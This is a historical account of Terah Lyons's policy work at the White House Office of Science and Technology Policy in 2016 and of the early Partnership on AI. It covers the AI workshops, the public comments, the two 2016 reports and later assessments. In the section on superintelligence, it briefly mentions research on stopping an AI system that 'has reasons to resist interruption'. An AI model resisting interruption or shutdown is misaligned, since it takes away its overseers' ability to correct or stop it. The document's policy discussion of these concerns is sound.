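# Terah Lyons at the White House and the Partnership on AI, 2015–2021

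## Lyons's White House post and the 2016 AI workshops

Terah Lyons is an American technology policy specialist who worked on artificial intelligence in the White House under President Barack Obama. From October 2017 to January 2021 she was the first executive director of the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced in September 2016 to develop good practice in AI. In 2016 the White House held public workshops on AI, invited written comments and published reports. The Partnership later brought companies, academics and civil society groups together on much the same subjects. It is harder than her biographies suggest to tell how far the industry-founded Partnership adopted the government's ideas and ways of working, and how much of that was Lyons's doing, because nearly all of the work was collective and most of it was published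 under the names of committees.

### Three overlapping offices

Lyons, a Harvard graduate, joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 2015. Congress set up the office in 1976 to advise the president on policy and budgets involving science and technology, and John Holdren directed it under Obama. The US Chief Technology Officer (US CTO), a senior technology adviser, worked inside OSTP. Megan Smith held that post in 2016. *Office of the Chief Technology Officer*, a White House web page on her team's work, listed AI alongside autonomous vehicles, data privacy and radio spectrum.

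The third body is the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science and technology policy across executive branch agencies. Holdren managed the council as part of his OSTP job, so an OSTP adviser could work for the US CTO while serving on a council subcommittee, as Lyons later did.

Lyons was a policy advisor to the US CTO. The Skoll Foundation's speaker biography, *Terah Lyons*, gives the fullest description of her work. It lists AI, robotics policy, the entry of civil and commercial drones into US airspace, and advice on federal policy for automated vehicles, with some work on diversity in the technology industry. The combination made sense at the time because cars and aircraft were the products in which federal safety rules already affected the use of AI.

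### The announcement and the subcommittee

Ed Felten, a computer scientist and then deputy US CTO, opened the consultation on 3 May 2016. His announcement, which Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) reprinted, said that OSTP would co-host four public workshops, which would contribute to a public report later that year. It also said that a new group of officials from across the government would meet for the first time the following week. The reasons he gave were that progress had sped up sharply after several slow years, and that AI systems could "behave in surprising ways" just as people were starting to rely on them.

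The group was the NSTC's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. It reported to the council's Committee on Technology, which Thomas Kalil of OSTP chaired, according to the White House's *NSTC Committee on Technology*. Its charter ran from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017 and gave it seven functions, which its co-chair Michael Garris set out in a later slide talk (Garris, in *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*). The members were to:

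- advise the committee, the council and the president's office on federal AI efforts;
- coordinate the use of AI in government operations;
- support the coordination of federally funded research;
- help agencies work together on policy, testing, standards, education and privacy;
- bring AI into federal efforts to diversify the science and engineering workforce;
- publish a strategic plan for unclassified research;
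- report to federal officials on AI in government and in the private sector.

Felten was the other co-chair. Garris came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which the subcommittee produced that October, lists twenty departments and agencies as subcommittee members. They range from the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency to the Social Security Administration and the Departments of Labor and Education. Seven offices of the president's staff also took part. Lyons was executive secretary, the only officer listed besides the two co-chairs. The executive secretary of such a body usually handles meetings, drafts and correspondence, so the job was central to the work but did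 not carry a chair's authority.

No company, university or charity had a seat. Outsiders could speak at the workshops and send in comments, but officials wrote the report.

### The five workshops

The council gave these dates, titles and co-hosts in its October report:

| Date (2016) | City | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | AI, law and governance | National Economic Council; University of Washington |
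| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI; Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | AI technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts of AI | National Economic Council; New York University |

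The Palo Alto workshop, held at Stanford, was an addition to the original schedule, which Inside Privacy (2016) listed the day after Felten's announcement. OSTP still referred to four workshops in a notice of 27 June, four days after the Stanford event. The event was part of the Global Entrepreneurship Summit, which the US government was hosting on the campus that week, and officials seem to have added it to the workshop series late. Stanford News' *At Stanford, experts explore artificial intelligence's social benefits* (2016) described a four-hour evening with 15 speakers and an audience of more than 300. Smith gave the government keynote.

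The Seattle workshop featured many lawyers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a short account by the local host, the Tech Policy Lab, names the law professors Ryan Calo and Jack Balkin among the speakers, along with computer scientists such as Oren Etzioni and Pedro Domingos.

The Washington workshop left the longest written record. Hager, Drobnis and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, described it under four headings: urban computing, sustainability, health and public welfare. Lyons was one of eleven authors. Much of the paper consists of working examples. Traffic signals in Pittsburgh that adjusted to approaching cars had cut travel times by 25 percent and waiting times by over 40 percent. Another project predicted where elephant poachers would strike and planned rangers' patrols to match. Hager and colleagues accepted that ethical, safety and legal worries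 were legitimate, but complained that these were drawing attention while present benefits went unnoticed. They called for lower standards for testing new AI and transport models, arguing that trials could inform regulators before a full roll-out. It is unclear whether Lyons contributed to that passage.

Three weeks later, the Pittsburgh workshop took nearly the opposite approach. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the organisers wrote that many technical leaders saw the need for confidence in safety as the main limit on the use of AI. Their example was a driverless car going through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. They added that the problem gets harder when a system keeps changing its behaviour through learning, or when it interacts with other systems that are also learning. They wanted AI researchers to work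 with engineers who specialise in establishing that systems are safe.

The New York workshop covered inequality, labor, healthcare and ethics over the next five to ten years. Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who had also spoken in Seattle, and Meredith Whittaker of Google co-chaired it, according to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*. They made it a yearly symposium called AI Now. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017), the hosts noted that it had begun in partnership with OSTP. The 2016 discussions therefore continued at AI Now as well as at the Partnership on AI.

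Alongside each of the five public events, the outside co-hosts organised separate meetings or conference sessions, which government staff also attended. In New York, according to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts attended a day-long closed workshop before a free public programme in the evening. Carnegie Mellon held a technical workshop on 27 June, after an open call for papers, and planned to present the results at the public meeting the next day.

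The council reported that more than 2,000 people attended the public events and over 3,500 more watched the Washington workshop online. The Computing Community Consortium, which co-hosted that workshop, counted about 300 people in the room. Another 300 or so attended at Stanford, which leaves around 1,400 for Seattle, Pittsburgh and New York combined. The council published no breakdown.

### Future founders of the Partnership in the room

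Two of PAI's future interim co-chairs took part. Eric Horvitz, a managing director at Microsoft Research, gave one of the two keynotes in Washington. He then appeared in the opening session of the technical workshop in Pittsburgh. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists him directly after Felten. Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain and later a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke the same day.

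At the White House workshop in New York, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the company's health projects in Britain were subject to an independent review panel and to stricter data privacy rules than those in the United States, GeekWire reported. DeepMind had also set up forums to hear from patients and clinicians. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard replied, with some sarcasm, that he could have started much faster in America, where "you just get the data". Google's Open Research group and Microsoft Research both supported the workshop. Google and Microsoft, two of the Partnership's founding companies, announced it less than three months later.

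Horvitz and Suleyman had seen at first hand which subjects OSTP had picked and how it mixed experts with the public. That does not establish that the workshops prompted the Partnership, since the companies could have been talking among themselves well before May. Lyons had no role at PAI until the following year.

### The request for comments

At Stanford, Smith asked how the government could be sure of "bringing everyone into this conversation" and said that anyone would be able to submit their views. The channel was a Request for Information (RFI), a formal government invitation for written public comments. OSTP published it on 27 June, after three of the five workshops, and closed it on 22 July.

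The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed eleven topics. The first four matched the themes of the original workshops: law and governance, public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. Most of the others concerned research: its basic questions and gaps, scientific training, work across disciplines, and useful data sets. One covered the use of prizes and purchase commitments to speed up socially useful applications, and the last was open to anything else. Respondents did not have to answer every question, and OSTP would not consider replies over 2,000 words. They could respond by web form, fax or post. Faxes and letters were to be addressed to Lyons, who was also the contact for further information.

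The Office of Science and Technology Policy received 161 responses and printed them with little sign of filtering in *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The first is a long paper from the head of Skymind, an AI company, on city infrastructure, medical diagnosis and the loss of trucking jobs. A few pages later, someone signing as a concerned truck driver makes the same point about jobs in three sentences. A software engineer asks for a replacement for the PDF format, which machines read badly, and another contributor welcomes our new artificial overlords. There were fewer than 161 contributors, because one man sent three consecutive entries and a student sent the same text twice.

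The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the long-term risks of AI, also sent a submission. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), MIRI later called the outcome "very promising" because officials had backed research on longer-term capabilities.

On 6 September, Felten and Lyons (2016) announced in a joint post the release of the comments and a further White House event on AI at a conference in October. By then the report was nearly finished. According to Garris, officials drafted it from May to September, so they were writing while still gathering public input and had at most ten weeks after the deadline to consider the written comments.

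### Lyons's own part

Official documents show that Lyons was the subcommittee's executive secretary and the named contact for the public comments, and that she co-signed the post that released them and co-wrote the Washington write-up. She also spoke for OSTP elsewhere that year. *Data Innovation Day 2016* (2016) lists her as a speaker alongside a Google researcher and a federal trade commissioner.

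The biographies give Lyons a larger role, but they describe it differently. The Skoll Foundation's biography states that she "helped establish and direct" the White House Future of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, the umbrella name for the workshops, comments and reports. ChIPs Network's *Terah Lyons* states that she "co-directed" it. Stanford HAI's *Terah Lyons* states that she "led policy on AI and emerging technologies" at OSTP. Speakers usually supply such texts themselves, and the council's report lists no director or co-director of the initiative.

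The workshop hosts' accounts suggest that Felten was the public lead. He spoke in Seattle and opened both days in Pittsburgh, while Smith spoke in Palo Alto and another OSTP adviser, Lynn Overmann, gave the second keynote in Washington. Lyons does not appear in the Pittsburgh programme, in Stanford's report of its evening or among the speakers the Tech Policy Lab named. The record lacks an account by Felten, Smith or another colleague of who did what. Most likely, Felten led the workshops and Lyons did much of the organising under him, in which case "co-directed" would slightly overstate her role without being false.

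Lyons has mostly described the work as a collective effort. In an interview for Nextgov's *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About* (2017), she called the first report "an interagency effort" that grew out of the public outreach. She also said that policy on automation needed people from economics, technology, industry and academia, and "even those who might be affected". She told EY (2018) that Obama had taken a personal interest in the AI work.

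In *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, Lyons (2018) told a congressional subcommittee that PAI was "multistakeholder" by design. The term describes a process that brings companies, researchers, civil society and sometimes government together to work out shared positions. She said that for-profit and nonprofit members had equal representation on PAI's board, and that each working group had one co-chair from each group of members. She added that civil society groups needed support to take part fully, because the work was often unpaid.

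By that standard, the 2016 consultation was broad but not fully multistakeholder. OSTP chose the subjects and heard from anyone who attended or wrote in, including the truck driver and the man from Microsoft. It kept the drafting inside the government, and outside participants had no vote on the text.

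## The two 2016 reports and what became of their advice

Two reports on AI followed from the workshops and public comments of 2016. The National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016, together with a plan for federal research. The Executive Office of the President published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* on 20 December, a month before Donald Trump took office. Lyons had a part in both, but they are committee documents, so particular passages cannot be attributed to her.

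### Twenty-three recommendations

The October report contains 23 numbered recommendations, 19 of them for federal bodies. The other four are for public and private institutions in general (Recommendation 1), industry (12), schools and universities (18), and AI and safety professionals (19). The report does not recommend creating a new regulator or having Congress pass an AI law.

| Subject | Numbers | Main advice |
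|---|---|---|
| Public benefit | 1–2 | Apply AI to social problems; release government data for training AI |
| Government's own use | 3–4 | Build up agencies' ability to use AI; share good practice |
| Regulation and transport | 5–9 | Bring technical experts into rule-making; adapt the rules for driverless cars and drones |
| Monitoring | 10–12 | Track milestones at home and abroad, with industry's help |
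| Research and workforce | 13–14 | Fund basic and long-term research; study the supply of AI workers |
| Economy | 15 | Publish a second report, on jobs, by the end of the year |
| Fairness and safety | 16–19 | Check systems that help decide about people; teach ethics; develop AI safety engineering |
| International affairs and security | 20–23 | Plan work with other countries; connect AI and cybersecurity staff; finish a policy on autonomous weapons |

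The council wanted agencies to start from existing regulations. If those regulations covered a risk, officials should first ask whether they addressed it adequately, and only then consider adapting them. The council also wanted officials to count the dangers AI removes as well as those it adds, and to look for ways to limit compliance costs. It said RFI respondents generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time.

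The report's worked example was cars and drones, both in Lyons's portfolio. There was about one death per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads, so to match human drivers a driverless car must handle many rare situations, few of which appear in training data. Carmakers had nothing comparable to commercial aviation's ways of sharing incident data across the industry, and Recommendation 7 was for the Department of Transportation to work with companies on sharing more data.

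For drones, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had just done roughly what the council advised. Its August 2016 rule allowed commercial drones under 55 pounds to fly by day, no higher than 400 feet and within the operator's sight. The FAA planned to relax those limits as evidence of safety came in. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, later cited the rule as an example of regulation that speeds up adoption. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, said the clear rules led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. The approach is less useful for a general-purpose AI model because no single agency is responsible for it, whereas drones already had a regulator.

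### Fairness and safety

The council's leading example of unfairness was risk-assessment tools, which are software or scoring formulas that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, had published evidence that one commercial tool produced racially biased scores. PAI later also examined risk-assessment tools.

The council thought good intentions were not enough to prevent this, and it borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Suppose a company trains a model to spot false names. Invented names tend to be fanciful, so the model learns to treat a first name that appears only once in the data as suspicious. It will then flag people from a small ethnic group with its own first names more often, even if the data represent the population accurately and the developers have no prejudice.

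Recommendation 16 was that federal agencies should be especially careful when AI helps them make important decisions about people, and should have evidence from testing that the system works and is fair. Recommendation 17 extended the idea to state and local governments through their federal grants. Agencies should review the grant terms so that AI bought with the money would work "in a sufficiently transparent fashion" and be supported by evidence. This was a clever use of existing powers because it could reach local police and courts without a new law, though it did not cover private employers or lenders.

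Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, thought this far too weak. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he argued that the public should have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He accepted that such openness could help people build dangerous systems, and proposed that governments look for powerful AI much as they look for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The privacy group EPIC was friendlier. Its notice, *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence*, highlighted a line saying that practitioners must make AI systems "open, transparent, and understandable". But that line comes from the council's conclusion, and no recommendation made anyone responsible for carrying it out.

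The council said that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if its makers could not justifiably trust it to be safe and controllable. In Recommendation 19 it asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to "continue progress toward a mature field of AI safety engineering". Its model was older branches of engineering, which began as the craft of talented amateurs and developed established theory and trained specialists, while AI was still partly a craft.

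The Association for the Advancement of AI had gone further in its RFI comment, which MIRI excerpted, and asked for a new discipline of AI safety engineering with funded research. It also suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them. Recommendation 19 included the new discipline but no funding for it.

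### Would the policies be the same either way?

The council distinguished Narrow AI, built for specific tasks such as translation or driving, from General AI, a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person at every cognitive task. It saw a "broad chasm" between the two and agreed with what it called the private-sector expert consensus that General AI was at least decades away. In their covering letter, John Holdren and Megan Smith wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to reach broad human-level intelligence within 20 years.

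Public commenters had disagreed about the dangers of AI. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, proposed research on problems such as how to stop a system that has reasons to resist interruption. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, replied that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

The council decided that worries about superintelligent General AI "should have little impact on current policy", because in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the worries were justified. It argued that work on existing security, privacy and safety problems would build the capacity to handle bigger ones, and that some research money should go to longer-term capabilities. Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired*. He thought it somewhat prudent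 to set benchmarks for general intelligence, so that a later generation could "see it coming and figure it out".

This argument works well for one class of policy. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also reject the idea of impending superintelligence, listed measures that would help however AI develops, including technical expertise in government, transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems. Recommendations 5 and 10 fit easily on that list.

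However, the same two authors, who share the council's outlook, found some policies that suit only one view of AI. Encouraging competition and open models makes society more resilient if AI is an ordinary technology, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They think restricting who can build powerful AI would do harm, but they concede that it looks appealing, and possibly necessary, to anyone who expects superintelligence.

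A deliberate slowdown is the case that most weakens the council's argument. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a July 2026 plan for a deal between the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Development that might otherwise take one year would take perhaps ten. This would require enormous sacrifices, and hardly any government would make them without taking the danger seriously. But if the danger is real, refusing could be the worst possible mistake. Such a deal would also take years to negotiate, so governments would have to start before they knew for certain whether the danger was real. The council's claim was therefore safe only while General AI was far off, which made it dependent on the forecast.

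That forecast was less well supported than the covering letter suggested. The council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level General AI by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036, unless much of the probability fell in the last four years. The council did call the survey highly uncertain, and it cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin toss. The covering letter to the December report softened the wording to "unlikely" without explanation.

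The council partly addressed all this in Recommendations 10 to 12. Officials would watch for milestones and report to senior leaders, who could presumably change course. But the council gave that job to a subcommittee whose charter ran only until July 2017, and it did not say what the government should do once a milestone was reached.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since defended ordinary policy on different grounds. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argued that restrictions on AI would gain a few months at most, because open models soon catch up with the best closed ones. They thought the money would do more good protecting hospitals and power grids from cyberattack, or screening orders for synthetic DNA. This argument is persuasive about misuse by criminals and terrorists, but it does much less to answer people who fear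 losing control of the AI itself. Kapoor and Narayanan also admitted that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures both camps support, such as transparency and auditing.

### The December report on jobs

Recommendation 15 had called for a report on jobs by the end of the year, and the White House delivered it eleven days before the deadline. A team from five of the president's offices wrote it: OSTP, the budget office, the Council of Economic Advisers, the National Economic Council and the Domestic Policy Council. The heads of the three councils signed the covering letter with Holdren and Smith. Nextgov described Lyons as a co-author, which is plausible given OSTP's role, though the report credits only offices, not individual staff.

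The team had two very different estimates of the share of US jobs at risk from automation. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had asked AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could take over in the next decade or two, and concluded that 47 percent of jobs were at risk. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked at the separate tasks within each job. Most jobs mix tasks that machines can do with tasks they cannot, so the researchers' estimate was only 9 percent.

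The Council of Economic Advisers then sorted the Oxford results by pay. The figure was 83 percent for jobs that paid less than $20 an hour, 31 percent for those between $20 and $40, and 4 percent for those above $40. It is not quite clear what these numbers measure, because the text calls them the share of jobs that would come under pressure, while the chart labels them as median probabilities of automation. They also depend entirely on the higher estimate. But the OECD study found the same pattern by education, with 44 percent of workers who had not finished high school holding highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree.

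In their most detailed calculation, the economists estimated that automated vehicles would threaten or substantially change between 2.2 and 3.1 million of about 3.7 million driving jobs. They put the share at 80 to 100 percent for heavy truck drivers but only 30 to 40 percent for school bus drivers, who also have to look after children. They did not count any new jobs, and they warned that the changes might take decades.

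The Executive Office of the President proposed three strategies:

- invest in AI, including research, a more diverse workforce and policies to protect competition;
- educate and train people for future jobs, from early childhood to retraining in mid-career;
- support workers through the change, with stronger unemployment insurance, new wage insurance and more bargaining power.

The team wrote that most of these would be important with or without AI. This is the October argument again, and it works better for jobs. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a White House web summary with the same title, said the outcome could range from no large new effect to a serious shock. The team also wrote that if many people lost their jobs, the government would need to consider "more robust interventions", such as programmes to create work. The council had offered no such fallback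 for General AI.

### A layup for the next administration

In March 2017 Lyons told Nextgov that the December report was meant as "a sort of layup to this incoming administration". She said its timing showed that it was intended to give Trump's officials some context and a set of policy options. She also said that large, dramatic effects had not yet appeared and that ideas such as Finland's basic income trial needed testing before anyone copied them.

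Lyons doubted that anyone would act on the advice. The new president had not yet chosen an OSTP director, a US CTO or a chair for the Council of Economic Advisers, and it was "not clear" to her that the subject was a priority. Asked what companies could do instead, she suggested that they retrain their own workers.

Remarks by the Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, partly supported her doubts the same month. He was "not worried at all" about robots taking jobs in the near term because he thought that was 50 to 100 years away, according to Nextgov's *Trump’s Treasury Secretary Says One of the Top Threats to US Jobs* (2017). Fortune (2017) noted that his remarks caused outrage.

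The October report came out in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, so it drew less attention than it might have, according to *What to Learn from US Govt Strategy on AI*, a post by the economists Agrawal, Goldfarb and Joshua Gans (2016). The Conversation's *China is catching up to the US on artificial intelligence research* reported little federal action between the Obama report and Trump's executive order of 11 February 2019. That order told agencies to invest in AI, train workers and open up federal data, all of which the council had recommended.

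China may have paid more attention to the reports than the United States did. In July 2017 it announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Metz (2018), in *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*, wrote that the American reports appeared to have prompted the plan. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), an op-ed from the Washington think tank CNAS, made the same point in its title.

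### The forecasts in 2026

The 20-year forecast about General AI has ten years left, but the gap between existing AI and General AI has narrowed a great deal. Researchers at the 2016 workshops suggested signs that General AI might be coming, including a single method doing work that then required several, and transfer learning, in which a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to write Russian poetry. Today's language models routinely show both signs. They have also gone well beyond what officials had in mind. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, after about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*).

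Experts still disagree about the rest. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a forecaster with an excellent record, said 2047. Those dates fit Holdren and Smith's view, although the survey set a higher bar than theirs by comparing AI with professionals at the 90th percentile. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees sharply. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its members expected AI to start improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years. It was overconfident to write "very unlikely", even if the date turns out to be right.

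The jobs forecast looks worse, at least on who would be hurt first. The 2016 team expected AI to put pressure on low-paid workers with little education, partly because it thought AI could not match human creativity or judgment. So far the warning signs are mostly in office jobs. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US counted about 700,000 fewer white-collar jobs than in April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million, according to *1m+ missing jobs*, a November 2026 Axios story. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

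AI may not be the main cause of the drop in youth hiring. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). The writer Derek Thompson, in an essay that Kapoor and Narayanan answered for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that US unemployment was below five percent and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. The case for retraining and better unemployment insurance holds whether or not AI is the main cause, but a programme aimed mainly at truck drivers and cashiers would miss the graduates who cannot find a first job.

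### Recommendation 12 and the state laws

Recommendation 12 was that companies should tell the government how their AI work was going in general, and whether they were likely to reach any milestones soon. This request had no deadline or penalty. The council had reason to worry about this, because it expected monitoring to get harder if competition made the laboratories more secretive.

Two states have passed laws requiring some reporting, as The Paypers (2026) explains in *New York RAISE Act*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for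 a first violation.

There is no evidence that either law was based on the 2016 report. The states have made reporting compulsory, but the incident reports come after something has gone wrong, whereas the council wanted companies to tell the federal government in advance what their systems would soon be able to do.

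## Building the Partnership on AI, 2017–2018

The White House reports of 2016 left much of the work on good practice to industry and the professions. PAI's five founding companies (counting Google and its subsidiary DeepMind as one) had already promised to do some of it when they announced the organisation in New York on 28 September 2016, two weeks before the first report came out. Lyons was still at OSTP. When she became executive director a year later, PAI already had principles, a board and a list of planned projects.

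### The founders' design

The founding press release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), outlined the main features of the organisation Lyons later ran. PAI would do research, recommend best practices and publish its work under an open licence. The companies would supply money and researchers but share board seats equally with outsiders such as academics and user groups. PAI did "not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies".

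Conn (2016) named Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind as the interim co-chairs. Both had spoken at that summer's White House workshops. In Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016), Horvitz described two problems he wanted PAI to work on. The first was that designers often do not know their training data are biased until someone points out a bad decision. The second was that AI systems had become much better at reaching conclusions than at explaining them, so a doctor might learn that a patient was likely to be readmitted to hospital without learning why. Horvitz thought PAI's research could help regulators see where rules might be appropriate.

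Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, suspected that the companies were trying, at least in part, to calm public fears about AI. But Lyons later told VentureBeat that PAI came from research leaders who had known each other for years, and that the companies' communications departments were not involved. She was not there at the time, but Horvitz's recollections mostly support her account. He felt free to make decisions for Microsoft while the founders were drafting their principles, though he sensed that lawyers at some of the other companies were checking how the wording would affect business.

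The founders called these principles tenets. There are eight, which Lyons attached to her 2018 testimony to Congress. Members of PAI undertake to:

1. seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible;
2. educate and listen to the public, and ask for feedback on PAI's priorities;
3. support open research and discussion on the ethical, social, economic and legal effects of AI;
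4. keep AI research accountable to a broad range of stakeholders;
5. include business representatives, so that PAI understands the concerns of particular industries;
6. protect privacy and security, respect the interests of people AI may affect, make AI robust and reliable, and oppose uses that would violate human rights or international conventions;
7. make the operation of AI systems understandable to people;
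8. build cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers.

### The board and its plans before October 2017

Apple joined in January 2017, and the board added six directors from outside the founding companies at the same time. Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI* listed all twelve directors. The six outsiders came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the MacArthur Foundation, OpenAI, the Association for the Advancement of AI, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank.

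Two of them had links to the White House work. Dario Amodei, by then at OpenAI, had spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop. Jason Furman of the Peterson Institute had been Obama's top economic adviser (Ravipati, 2017, *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board*). He chaired the Council of Economic Advisers while it worked on the December 2016 report on jobs. PAI therefore had a former Obama official much more senior than Lyons on its board nine months before it appointed her.

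The directors made most of their early plans at a two-day retreat in Chicago. Their guests included James Manyika, director of the McKinsey Global Institute, and Julia Angwin, the journalist who had led ProPublica's investigation of risk scores. In May 2017 the Partnership on AI announced that the directors had agreed to set up working groups, a fellowship for people at nonprofits, a best-paper award and a series of AI Grand Challenges on long-term social problems. PAI also announced 22 new Partners, among them Human Rights Watch, UNICEF and Intel, and said it was looking for an executive director.

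### The appointment

Lyons left government in March 2017 and was a technology policy fellow at Mozilla before she joined the Partnership on AI (PAI), according to Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Taps Obama Administration Tech Adviser as Director*. PAI announced her appointment on 17 October, along with 21 new Partners, who joined 32 existing ones. Seventeen of the new Partners were nonprofits or academic bodies, including Amnesty International and the Oxford Internet Institute. The other four were Accenture, Affectiva, Element AI and Nvidia.

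Some of the new Partners had been involved in the 2016 workshops. The Tech Policy Lab had hosted the Seattle workshop, and the AI Now Institute had grown out of the New York one. OSTP and PAI probably went to the same organisations because few were working on AI policy at the time. Lyons had little time to recruit the new Partners through her White House contacts, since they joined on the day PAI announced her appointment. The Association for the Advancement of AI, which had co-hosted the Washington workshop, was already a Partner by then.

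The founders had designed PAI before Lyons arrived. Her immediate tasks were to create a steering committee of advisers from different sectors, set priorities within each of PAI's subjects, and start the working groups. The following week, the Partners met in Berlin to begin. Progress was slow. Lyons told VentureBeat in 2019 that PAI had "barely been operational for a year", partly because the industry's six fiercest competitors had first needed to agree on a memorandum of understanding.

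### How it worked

PAI wrote the equal split on the board into its bylaws. According to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*, Google and DeepMind share one seat, which rotates between them each year. The directors approve new Partners and the overall research strategy, but do not decide what individual projects conclude. The six large companies provided the original funding through multi-year grants. Corporate money generally goes to PAI as a whole, so that a company cannot pay for a particular project and then influence its findings. This protects individual projects reasonably well, but a company that disliked PAI's work in general could still stop giving when its grant ran out.

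The programme had six subjects, which PAI called thematic pillars:

- AI, labor and the economy;
- safety-critical AI, meaning AI in fields such as healthcare and transport, where mistakes can kill;
- fair, transparent and accountable AI;
- collaboration between people and AI systems;
- social and societal influences of AI, such as its effects on privacy and democracy;
- AI and social good.

The first three working groups covered labor, safety and fairness. Partners chose which groups to join, and each group had one co-chair from a company and one from a nonprofit. By April 2018 PAI had more than 50 members, and over 120 of their representatives were taking part in the groups, according to Lyons. The groups could produce research, proposed standards, policy recommendations or codes of conduct.

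PAI could not make anyone follow its tenets. Suleyman had promised "new models of open collaboration and accountability" at the launch (Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*), but the tenets provide for no inspections, deadlines or penalties. According to Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" them, which is so loose that it would be difficult to show that a company had broken one. The promise to oppose uses of AI that violate human rights is the most specific, but it leaves each member to decide which uses those are.

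Lyons told VentureBeat that organisations would "feel compelled to enact these standards" because they had helped to set them, and that this provided accountability "to a certain extent". She also said that companies could not veto work for making them look bad. Her argument about accountability is plausible for standards that are easy to follow, such as better documentation. It is much weaker when following a standard would mean giving up a profitable product, because a company could help write the standard and then ignore it.

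### The testimony of April 2018

On 18 April 2018 Lyons testified before a House subcommittee on information technology, at the last of its three hearings on AI. The other witnesses were Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association, Jack Clark of OpenAI and Ben Buchanan, a Harvard researcher.

In her written testimony, Lyons argued that a gap between the organisations developing AI and the people it affects would "both limit progress and cause harm". She said no single organisation or academic discipline could find the answers, so PAI needed members who disagreed but would listen to one another. She admitted that PAI's membership was not yet representative enough, and said it was developing "a full program of support and capacity-building" for civil society groups.

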